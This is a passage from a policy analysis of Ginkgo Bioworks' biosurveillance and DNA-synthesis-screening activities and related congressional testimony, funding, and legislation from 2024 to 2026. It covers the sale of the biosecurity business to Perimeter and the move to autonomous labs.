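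Kelly also proposed using bioradars for intelligence. He suggested putting them near conflict zones, refugee camps and high-security laboratories to find out whether a country was "leaking biothreats" or how advanced its research was. This may appeal to a committee on China, but it makes the public health work harder to sell abroad. A government that might host a sampling site to help its own hospitals has reason to hesitate if the operator has told Congress that the same equipment can be used to monitor foreign laboratories.

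### How often pandemics occur

Kelly cited research by Ginkgo's own epidemiologists to show that the need was urgent. He said the research suggested that natural pandemics were far from a "once in a century" risk. He linked to *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, a paper published by the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, but gave no figures from it.

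If severe pandemics happen once a century on average, the chance of one in any year is about 1 percent, and the chance of at least one in 25 years is 22 percent. If the annual chance is 3 percent, the 25-year chance is 53 percent. It is hard to tell from history which rate is closer, because severe pandemics are so rare that one more or one fewer in the record changes the answer. Researchers therefore rely on models, whose results depend on assumptions about how often animal viruses jump to people and how well countries respond.

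The epidemiologists worked for Ginkgo, which sells detection and gains from a high estimate, though that does not make their estimate wrong. Kelly's next sentence was about the risks from AI and biotechnology. He gave no estimate of those risks, and the paper he cited cannot be used to make one because it concerns natural outbreaks. The lack of an estimate hardly matters for ordinary biosurveillance, since even one severe pandemic a century would justify a good deal of spending, but it matters more for tools designed specifically to find engineered organisms.

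### Detecting an engineered organism

Ginkgo developed a tool for detecting engineered DNA with IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm. Kelly had first mentioned IARPA's program in this area to the Senate in 2020, and by 2024 he described the result as an AI-enabled tool that assesses whether someone has engineered a microbe and locates the change in its genome. Such software generally compares a sequence with its natural relatives and looks for pieces that do not belong, such as a gene from a distant species or a fragment that laboratories commonly use to move genes around. Ginkgo was also working with IARPA on a "flight recorder", a microbe that would store a record of its own gene activity in its DNA so that investigators could later reconstruct the conditions it had been exposed to.

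Neither Kelly, in 2024, nor McKnight, in answers a House committee published in 2025, gave an error rate for the detection tool. Without one, nobody can tell how useful the tool would be at an airport, where almost all samples would be natural. If it wrongly flagged 1 percent of natural samples, it would raise about 78 false alarms a year at 150 samples a week. Investigators would have to check every alarm to identify a real one.

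A correct detection of genetic engineering can also mislead, because people who have received the newest oral polio vaccine shed a genetically modified virus in their stool, which can end up in aircraft sewage. Kelly was careful on this point, writing that engineering would indicate that a pathogen "may have originated in a lab". The tool is probably most useful once an outbreak has given investigators a particular virus whose origin they need to determine.

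### The December 2025 hearing

McKnight, who still worked for Ginkgo, discussed the subject on December 17, 2025, at a hearing on AI and biosecurity held by the oversight subcommittee of the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The committee's summary, *O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology*, quotes abridged versions of two of his answers and does not include his prepared statement.

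Dan Crenshaw, a Texas Republican, asked how AI could do good in biosecurity. McKnight contrasted a "new incredible diversity of threats" with the federal government's select agent lists, which name dangerous pathogens and toxins that laboratories may handle only under special rules. A list works if attackers use known organisms, but somebody could use a biological design tool to make a toxin that isn't on any list. McKnight said that defenders could use the same tools to interpret samples, and that the goal was to go from "sequence detection to what the function is".

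Analysts usually identify a stretch of DNA by finding its closest match in a database. This fails when a designer changes the sequence but keeps its function. A witness who did not work for a company selling surveillance shared McKnight's concern. Pannu (2025), a physician at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told the same hearing in *Testimony of Jassi Pannu, MD* that existing models could help write sequences that evade safety screening software, and that researchers had already made working viruses that infect bacteria from genomes written entirely by AI.

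McKnight's solution needs labeled sequences, which Kelly had told Congress were scarce. For a pandemic virus, such labels would show which changes make it spread faster or escape a vaccine. Pannu said the government should restrict "comprehensive genotype-to-phenotype mappings for pandemic pathogens" in particular, because an attacker could train a model on them. She proposed five levels of control, with approved researchers working on the most sensitive data inside secure computing systems. Under these controls, a company like Ginkgo could still build its detector, but it could not freely share the data or perhaps the model.

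Most of the measures Pannu requested would apply before anyone released a pathogen. She wanted Congress to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, define which biological models were risky enough to need oversight. She also wanted Congress to fund the center's work on language models, AI agents and laboratory robots. Her other requests included federal rules on sensitive data, biosafety rules that cover AI-designed organisms, and a law on gene synthesis.

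Pannu emphasized prevention because it "saves lives" and costs less. Surveillance can only find a pathogen that is already infecting people, and even a week's notice may not be enough to stop a very contagious one. But surveillance works whatever the pathogen's origin, and Pannu accepted that controls on AI models do nothing about a virus that jumps from a bat. She recommended using AI to combine wastewater sequences with search queries and readings from wearable devices, and argued that government should invest because companies have too little market incentive to work on biodefense.

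The senior Democrats objected to the hearing itself in their opening statements. Pallone (2025) said that Republicans would discuss "hypothetical future threats from AI" but refused to hold a hearing on a measles outbreak in at least 13 states. He accused Republicans of taking health insurance from millions of people, and the Trump administration of canceling research on viruses and pandemic prevention and spreading falsehoods about vaccines. Clarke (2025) said that the country was less prepared than ever for a pandemic, whether the virus came from nature or AI.

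Much of this was part of a wider partisan dispute, but it shows a weakness in the case for bioradar. Kelly had told the House that "detection enables response", but it does so only if health departments have the staff to investigate a warning, hospitals can treat the sick and people will take a vaccine. Measles shows how little detection can achieve alone, because it still spreads even though doctors recognize it and an effective vaccine has existed for decades.

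### The money for surveillance

The Trump administration's budget request for fiscal year 2026 contained both the new spending on detection and the cuts that worried Pallone. It included $49.4 million, in a budget line for vaccines, for a new CDC program called Biothreat Radar. According to NACCHO, which represents county and city health officials, the request would also have cut CDC's budget by more than half, to $4.1 billion, and its emergency preparedness grants by $385 million. The cut to those grants, which help pay for responding to detected threats, was nearly eight times the funding proposed for Biothreat Radar.

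Congress rejected the overall cut. It gave CDC's main public health programs $9.227 billion for 2026, 0.2 percent less than the year before, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). That total does not show whether Biothreat Radar received its $49.4 million.

It was also unclear whether the program existed. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. wrote in the Wall Street Journal that CDC's "Biothreat Radar Detection System" could spot dangerous viruses early enough to prevent catastrophe. NOTUS reported in *RFK Jr. Touted a CDC Biosurveillance Program That Doesn’t Appear to Exist* that people inside and outside the agency said there was no such system yet. At the December hearing, McKnight also spoke of taking a sample "with Biothreat Radar" as something Ginkgo already did, though he may have meant the existing airport program or the company's own bioradars. CDC's fiscal year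 2027 request included money for the "development and deployment" of Biothreat Radar, including metagenomic sequencing at ports of entry, which suggests that much of it had yet to be built.

Ginkgo's share of the federal money is harder to establish. In his 2024 statement, Kelly called bioradars "absolutely essential" but did not ask for a particular sum, and CDC's descriptions of the airport program do not include what the company earned from it. Lobbying disclosures are a poor substitute for contract records because a company reports one quarterly total for all the issues it raised. The price of one federal award to Ginkgo's laboratory business is public. In December 2025, as Pannu told the subcommittee, Ginkgo announced a $47 million contract with Pacific Northwest National Laboratory for an autonomous lab, where robots run experiments planned by software.

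Ginkgo stood to gain from a bigger surveillance budget. Its *Building a Global Bioradar System with Ginkgo Biosecurity* used the CDC program as a model for what the company offered other governments, so the airport program was an advertisement for Ginkgo as well as a contract. CDC's praise for the program isn't fully independent either, because the agency ran it and CDC scientists co-wrote papers with Ginkgo scientists.

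Groups with less at stake than Ginkgo strongly support biosurveillance in general, but their support for Ginkgo's airport-based version is weaker. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a 2026 Harvard report by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, devotes a chapter to detection, including how to fund it, but puts prevention first. In *ASM Requests Increased FY27 NIH and CDC Funding*, the American Society for Microbiology sought $120 million for the National Wastewater Surveillance System, which links local treatment plants. The network received more than $500 million in pandemic relief between 2021 and 2024 but had no dedicated regular funding, according to the Washington Examiner's *CDC wastewater surveillance funding drying up*. Monitoring at treatment plants covers people who never fly and can track a disease once it is spreading inside the country, which airport monitoring cannot do.

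The Department of Homeland Security may provide new money. In September 2026 its research arm was planning "large investments" in biosurveillance, with more testing sites and industry partnerships, according to Wilkinson's *DHS plans ‘large investments’ in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities* (2026). Ginkgo had sold the business by then, so any contract for its former bioradars would go to McKnight's new company, Perimeter.

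## DNA synthesis screening and the sale of the biosecurity business, 2024–2026

DNA synthesis screening is meant to stop people from making dangerous pathogens, before biosurveillance is needed to detect them. Companies that sell made-to-order DNA check each order and customer before shipping. Ginkgo has a stake in screening because it buys huge amounts of synthetic DNA, has made some of its own and has taken federal money to improve screening software. In February 2026 it endorsed a bill to make screening mandatory, and three weeks later it announced that it was selling its biosecurity business.

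### How screening works

The NSCEB's *Gene Synthesis Security* (2024), a staff paper from the biotechnology commission that Kelly then chaired, describes roughly the following process as the best case. A customer sends a provider the DNA sequence they want. The provider, or a firm it hires, compares the sequence with a database of DNA from dangerous pathogens and toxins, and checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the DNA. If anything looks worrying, an employee may contact the customer. The provider then makes the DNA or refuses the order, and may alert the authorities.

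If a DNA synthesis provider keeps records of its orders, investigators can trace a pathogen to the customer who bought the DNA, even when the initial screening found nothing wrong.

The sequence check is difficult because harmless and dangerous microbes share many genes. About 70 percent of known virulence factors, the molecules that help a microbe cause disease, also occur in harmless bacteria, according to the Technical Consortium for DNA Synthesis Screening's *Comment on the Revised Screening Framework Guidance* (2022). Software therefore flags orders that only a specialist can judge. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins, said in NPR's *As Made-To-Order DNA Gets Cheaper, Keeping It Out Of The Wrong Hands* (2019) that the price of genes kept falling while screening costs were "kind of fixed". So screening takes up a growing share of a provider's revenue.

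The main weakness of a voluntary system is that companies can skip the checks. Some do so to save money, and the market then favors them over companies that pay for screening, as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) points out. Standards also vary among companies that do screen. One company filled an order for researchers assembling horsepox, a relative of smallpox, who had broken no rules. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a large DNA manufacturer, told NPR that Twist would have refused the order.

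The federal government issued voluntary guidelines for DNA synthesis screening in 2010. In April 2024, a White House framework required recipients of federal life sciences research funding to buy synthetic nucleic acids from providers that screen orders. A year later, President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace that framework, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, the federal health department's preparedness office.

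### What Ginkgo has said about screening

Ginkgo's fullest statement on screening is *Universal Platform to Prevent Illicit Gene Synthesis* (Boyle and Morhard, 2018), a short paper for a project of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological risks. Patrick Boyle was then Ginkgo's head of design, and Ryan Morhard was at the World Economic Forum. They proposed one screening system that all providers could share. They argued that DNA from one supplier is much like DNA from another, so customers choose on price and a company that screens is at a disadvantage. A shared system would spread the cost and let new companies screen from their first day.

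Boyle and Morhard were wary of regulation. They expected the technology to spread whatever governments did, and warned that "ineffective policy could hasten the development of black markets". They proposed that governments make screening a condition of doing business, but only as an option for the project to consider later.

NTI and the World Economic Forum convened a group to build such a system. In June 2022, sixteen of its organizers and members sent the health department the comment on virulence factors. They asked the government to set a clear minimum that companies new to screening could meet, and to treat the harder tasks as best practice. None of the signatories came from Ginkgo, but they included Diggans and two scientists from BGI, the Chinese company Kelly had warned Congress about.

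Ginkgo had a commercial interest in screening. In 2018 it won federal contracts worth up to $64 million for biosecurity products, chiefly better algorithms for checking DNA orders, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Synthetic Biology Behemoth Aims to Police Its Own Industry*. Most screening software looked for matches to known threats. Ginkgo planned to use models it had developed for finding useful sequences to predict whether an unfamiliar sequence could do harm. Kelly mentioned this work to the Senate in 2020 but did not ask for a screening law then or in his 2021 and 2024 statements.

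A web search found no comment from Ginkgo on the 2024 framework or on later White House and NIST requests, though the agencies' dockets may contain one. The search also found no evidence that Ginkgo is a member of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to screen orders.

Ginkgo's clearest position is its endorsement of the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which Senators Tom Cotton (R-Arkansas) and Amy Klobuchar (D-Minnesota) introduced in January 2026. *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework* (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, 2026) lists Ginkgo as a supporter alongside the NSCEB, Twist and others, but does not give the company's reasons.

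Twist has a clear reason to support the bill, since it already screens and the bill would impose the same cost on its cheaper rivals. Ginkgo mainly buys DNA, so a mandate could raise its costs slightly. But it had developed screening tools with public money, and an attack using synthetic DNA would damage the whole field. The bill would also regulate only those who sell DNA or the machines that make it. In 2019 Ginkgo was making part of its own supply, and the bill does not appear to cover DNA that a company makes only for its own experiments.

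### The NSCEB papers and Carlson's objection

NSCEB staff wrote the commission's April 2024 paper with advice from the commissioners and noted that it did not necessarily represent official positions. The paper is therefore weak evidence of Ginkgo's views or Kelly's, although he chaired the commission.

The staff identified several problems with the voluntary system:

- experts did not agree on which sequences should cause concern, beyond those from certain known pathogens
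- government and industry had issued different guidance
- the law did not require a provider to act on a suspicious order
- nobody could easily tell what each company did in practice
- strict American rules might drive customers and providers to countries without them

They also expected screening to work best against accidental orders and people with little skill, and did not think it would stop a sophisticated attacker. They wrote that AI might one day help design harmful sequences unlike any in the databases, but that this was probably beyond the technology of the time. By December 2025, Pannu was telling the House that existing models could help design such sequences.

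In June 2024, the NSCEB staff paper *Strengthening Gene Synthesis Security* proposed that Congress choose a body to set minimum standards for every provider based in the United States or shipping there. That body would test providers instead of accepting their word, and update the standards as it learned. Providers would report suspicious orders on a scale of seriousness, because many had set their own thresholds so high that they reported almost nothing. The staff warned that a rigid law could create "perverse incentives" and harm both security and the industry.

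In April 2024 the National Academies held a workshop on AI and automated laboratories at the NSCEB's request. In *Written comments for Artificial Intelligence and Automated Laboratories for Biotechnology*, Rob Carlson, known for charting the falling cost of DNA, called it a "reemergent hallucination" that restricting access to DNA synthesis would improve security. He argued that when a technology is widespread and its market is large, restrictions encourage piracy, which leaves everyone less secure. He thought the 2010 guidelines had already begun to do this. He wanted regulators to show that their rules would help before imposing them, and said he knew of no data suggesting that regulating such technologies improves security.

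Boyle and Morhard also feared black markets six years earlier, but they concluded that screening should be cheaper and easier, not that governments should leave it alone.

The main reply to Carlson disputes his premise that production is widely spread. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, reports in *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* that a small number of providers and countries supply most complex synthetic genes. IFP calls synthetic DNA the best chokepoint for stopping an engineered pandemic and estimates that screening by roughly 80 percent of commercial providers would meaningfully reduce the risk. In 2018 Boyle and Morhard put the consortium's share of world capacity at about 80 percent. IFP's figure is a share of providers, not capacity, and a few large companies can hold most of the capacity while many small ones do not screen.

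*It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, published in The Scientist, responds to Carlson from the experience of a DNA provider that already screens. It calls for national standards with real consequences for companies that don't screen.

Carlson's argument is strong against rules that make DNA slow to obtain or expensive for ordinary researchers, but weaker against screening that most customers barely notice, because those customers have little reason to look elsewhere. He is right that there is little evidence that screening helps. Twist had refused orders only "a handful of times" by 2019, according to NPR, and Diggans would not describe them. But refusals would also be rare if screening deterred people from trying, so the low number doesn't show whether screening works.

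### The sale of Ginkgo Biosecurity

On February 26, 2026, Ginkgo announced that it had agreed to sell its "non-core" biosecurity business to a group of investors in return for a minority stake in the new company (Ginkgo Bioworks, 2026). That source does not give the size of the stake. The sale closed in April.

The biosecurity business's revenue fell from $108 million in 2023 to $53 million in 2024 and $37 million in 2025. Providing the 2025 services cost $31.5 million, before research and general overheads. Ginkgo lost $313 million that year and ended it with $423 million in cash and securities. It expected to use up $125 million to $150 million during 2026, so it had good reason to stop funding a business that earned little.

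Kelly said that private investors were increasingly interested in defense technology and that the business would grow faster with their money. Ginkgo could then spend its own cash on autonomous labs. Two years earlier he had told Congress that bioradars were "absolutely essential". A service can be essential to a country and still be a poor investment for its provider. But the revenue figures suggest that governments were not buying the service on the scale he had recommended, and Ginkgo listed uncertain demand for "passive monitoring programs" among the risks to its investors.

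Kanders & Company, an investment firm, bought the biosecurity business, according to Crowell & Moring (2026), the law firm that represented it. The new company, Perimeter, raised $60 million in growth capital at closing. Kanders led the investment, joined by SCS Financial, Goldcrest Capital, Four Cities Capital and the Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund. McKnight became chief executive.

The sale did not end Ginkgo's interest in biosurveillance spending. If Perimeter wins more government contracts, Ginkgo's shares in it should gain value.

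### The June 2026 letter

On June 3, 2026, IFP and another think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation, published an open letter asking Congress to make screening and record keeping mandatory, according to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). McKnight signed the letter, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, as chief executive of Perimeter. Other signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and Geoff Ralston, founder of the Safe AI Fund, which appears to be the fund that had invested in Perimeter.

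The signatories wrote that AI systems now outperform virologists with PhDs on questions about laboratory procedures in their own specialties. They called the evidence on current threats "genuinely mixed" but argued that the case for screening did not depend on AI. McKnight's signature looks less self-interested than a request for more biosurveillance would, because a screening mandate would not fund Perimeter's sampling.

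Nobody from Ginkgo appears on the early list of signatories. Jason Gammack, who testified alongside Kelly in 2020, signed as head of the DNA manufacturer Ansa Biotechnologies. A co-founder of Emerald Cloud Lab, which like Ginkgo sells automated laboratory services, also signed. Ginkgo had endorsed the Senate bill four months earlier, so its absence from the list is weak evidence about its position.

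### The bill and the new federal policy

The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* would give the Commerce Department a year to write binding rules. Everyone who sells synthetic DNA or synthesis machines to people in the United States would have to screen orders and verify customers. Auditors would check compliance, partly through surprise tests. A court could fine a company up to $750,000 for a violation and an individual up to $500,000.

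The bill partly addresses the NSCEB staff's worry about business moving abroad, because it also covers foreign companies that sell to Americans. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that access to the American market could spread screening to other countries without a treaty. She also warns of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to suit itself. That risk is real when leading providers endorse the bill, but it doesn't make screening a bad idea.

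The Senate sent the bill to its Commerce Committee. As of November 12, 2026, neither that bill nor a related House bill, H.R. 10197, had become law. NTI was asking Congress to combine them early in its next term, which begins in January 2027. Bills that fail to pass before then lapse, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. In September, a House Science Committee subcommittee held a hearing titled *Balancing Biotechnology Innovation and Biosecurity*. The witnesses came from two think tanks and a university, not from Ginkgo or Perimeter.

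The White House acted first, replacing the 2024 framework on November 5 with a stricter policy that takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the main changes. Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and synthesis machines from certified suppliers. NIST, the federal standards agency, will test the screening systems those suppliers use. Suppliers must verify customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years.

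Outside testing is the biggest improvement, since the old framework relied on suppliers to vouch for their own compliance. In June 2025, Mackelprang of the Engineering Biology Research Consortium had recommended independent assessment of sequence screening.

The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Ginkgo's federal research contracts probably bring it under the rules, but a start-up funded by venture capital can still buy from a supplier that does not screen. Suppliers may decide to screen everyone, and the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt hopes they will, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of coverage in Science magazine. Gronvall pointed out that the policy applies to new synthesis machines but not to the many already in laboratories. She also wanted more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help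 against both natural and engineered outbreaks.

The policy also does not guarantee the funding NIST needs to carry out its duties. Drew Endy, a Stanford bioengineer, said the agency had a great deal to do in a short time. A future president could withdraw the policy, which is a strong reason to pass a law.

### Kelly's autonomous labs

After the sale, Kelly concentrated on selling autonomous labs. Factories have long used robots for repetitive tasks, but researchers perform many different procedures a few times each. In *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research*, published by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, Kelly says Ginkgo is solving the problem of this variety, much as Waymo developed cars that could handle unpredictable roads. He also imagines a hundred AI scientists working on different hypotheses and sharing raw results every day, so that a failed experiment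 in one project might help another.

Ginkgo's customers can send experiments to its Boston site, which it calls a cloud lab, or pay it to build a lab on their own premises. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, part of the Energy Department, chose the second option for the 97-instrument lab it ordered in 2025. Building labs for customers departs from the shared foundry that Kelly promoted to Congress in 2024. If customers can own their labs, there is less reason to treat Ginkgo's foundry as a national asset, but the case for American laboratory automation is no weaker.

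OpenAI's GPT-5 model designed experiments for the cloud lab in cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of cell machinery instead of in living cells, as Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* explains. Ginkgo's robots ran more than 30,000 experiments over six months, and the model cut the cost of making the protein by 40 percent, according to Michigan Public's *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (2026).

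Kelly now treats the government mainly as a customer. The February announcement made no policy request. His case for the labs still relies on China. TBPN Digest's *Jason Kelly on Ginkgo Bioworks* (2026) summarizes an interview in which he presented them as a way to counter the movement of drug discovery to China. It reports that the share of large drug companies' new drug candidates acquired from China rose from under 5 percent to over 40 percent in two years. Robots would help if cheaper scientists explain the shift, but much less if the reason is faster clinical trials. The closest Kelly came to a policy request was in November, when he called for Congress to protect "frontier bio labs".

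He has said less about the dangers. He told Michigan Public that he expected a "culture clash" when "everyday people can ask scientific questions". He seemed to regard this as more a social adjustment than a security problem. He and Reshma Shetty, another Ginkgo founder, said people still had to supply the right questions and limits for the experiments.

Endy was more worried. He said biology has been hard to misuse partly because it is hard to do, and that AI could let people with little or no training run experiments with questionable aims. He and several colleagues had written a report on how AI could help someone mass-produce viruses. He was also concerned about other countries' weapons programs. As a researcher, he said he was "thrilled" about AI in science, but he wanted rules in place well before a disaster.

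The screening bill that Ginkgo endorsed would only partly address that concern. It would require companies that sell DNA to verify their customers, but not companies that sell only time in an automated laboratory. Ginkgo could check its cloud lab customers voluntarily, as DNA providers have done since 2009, but a competitor could then save money by not checking.
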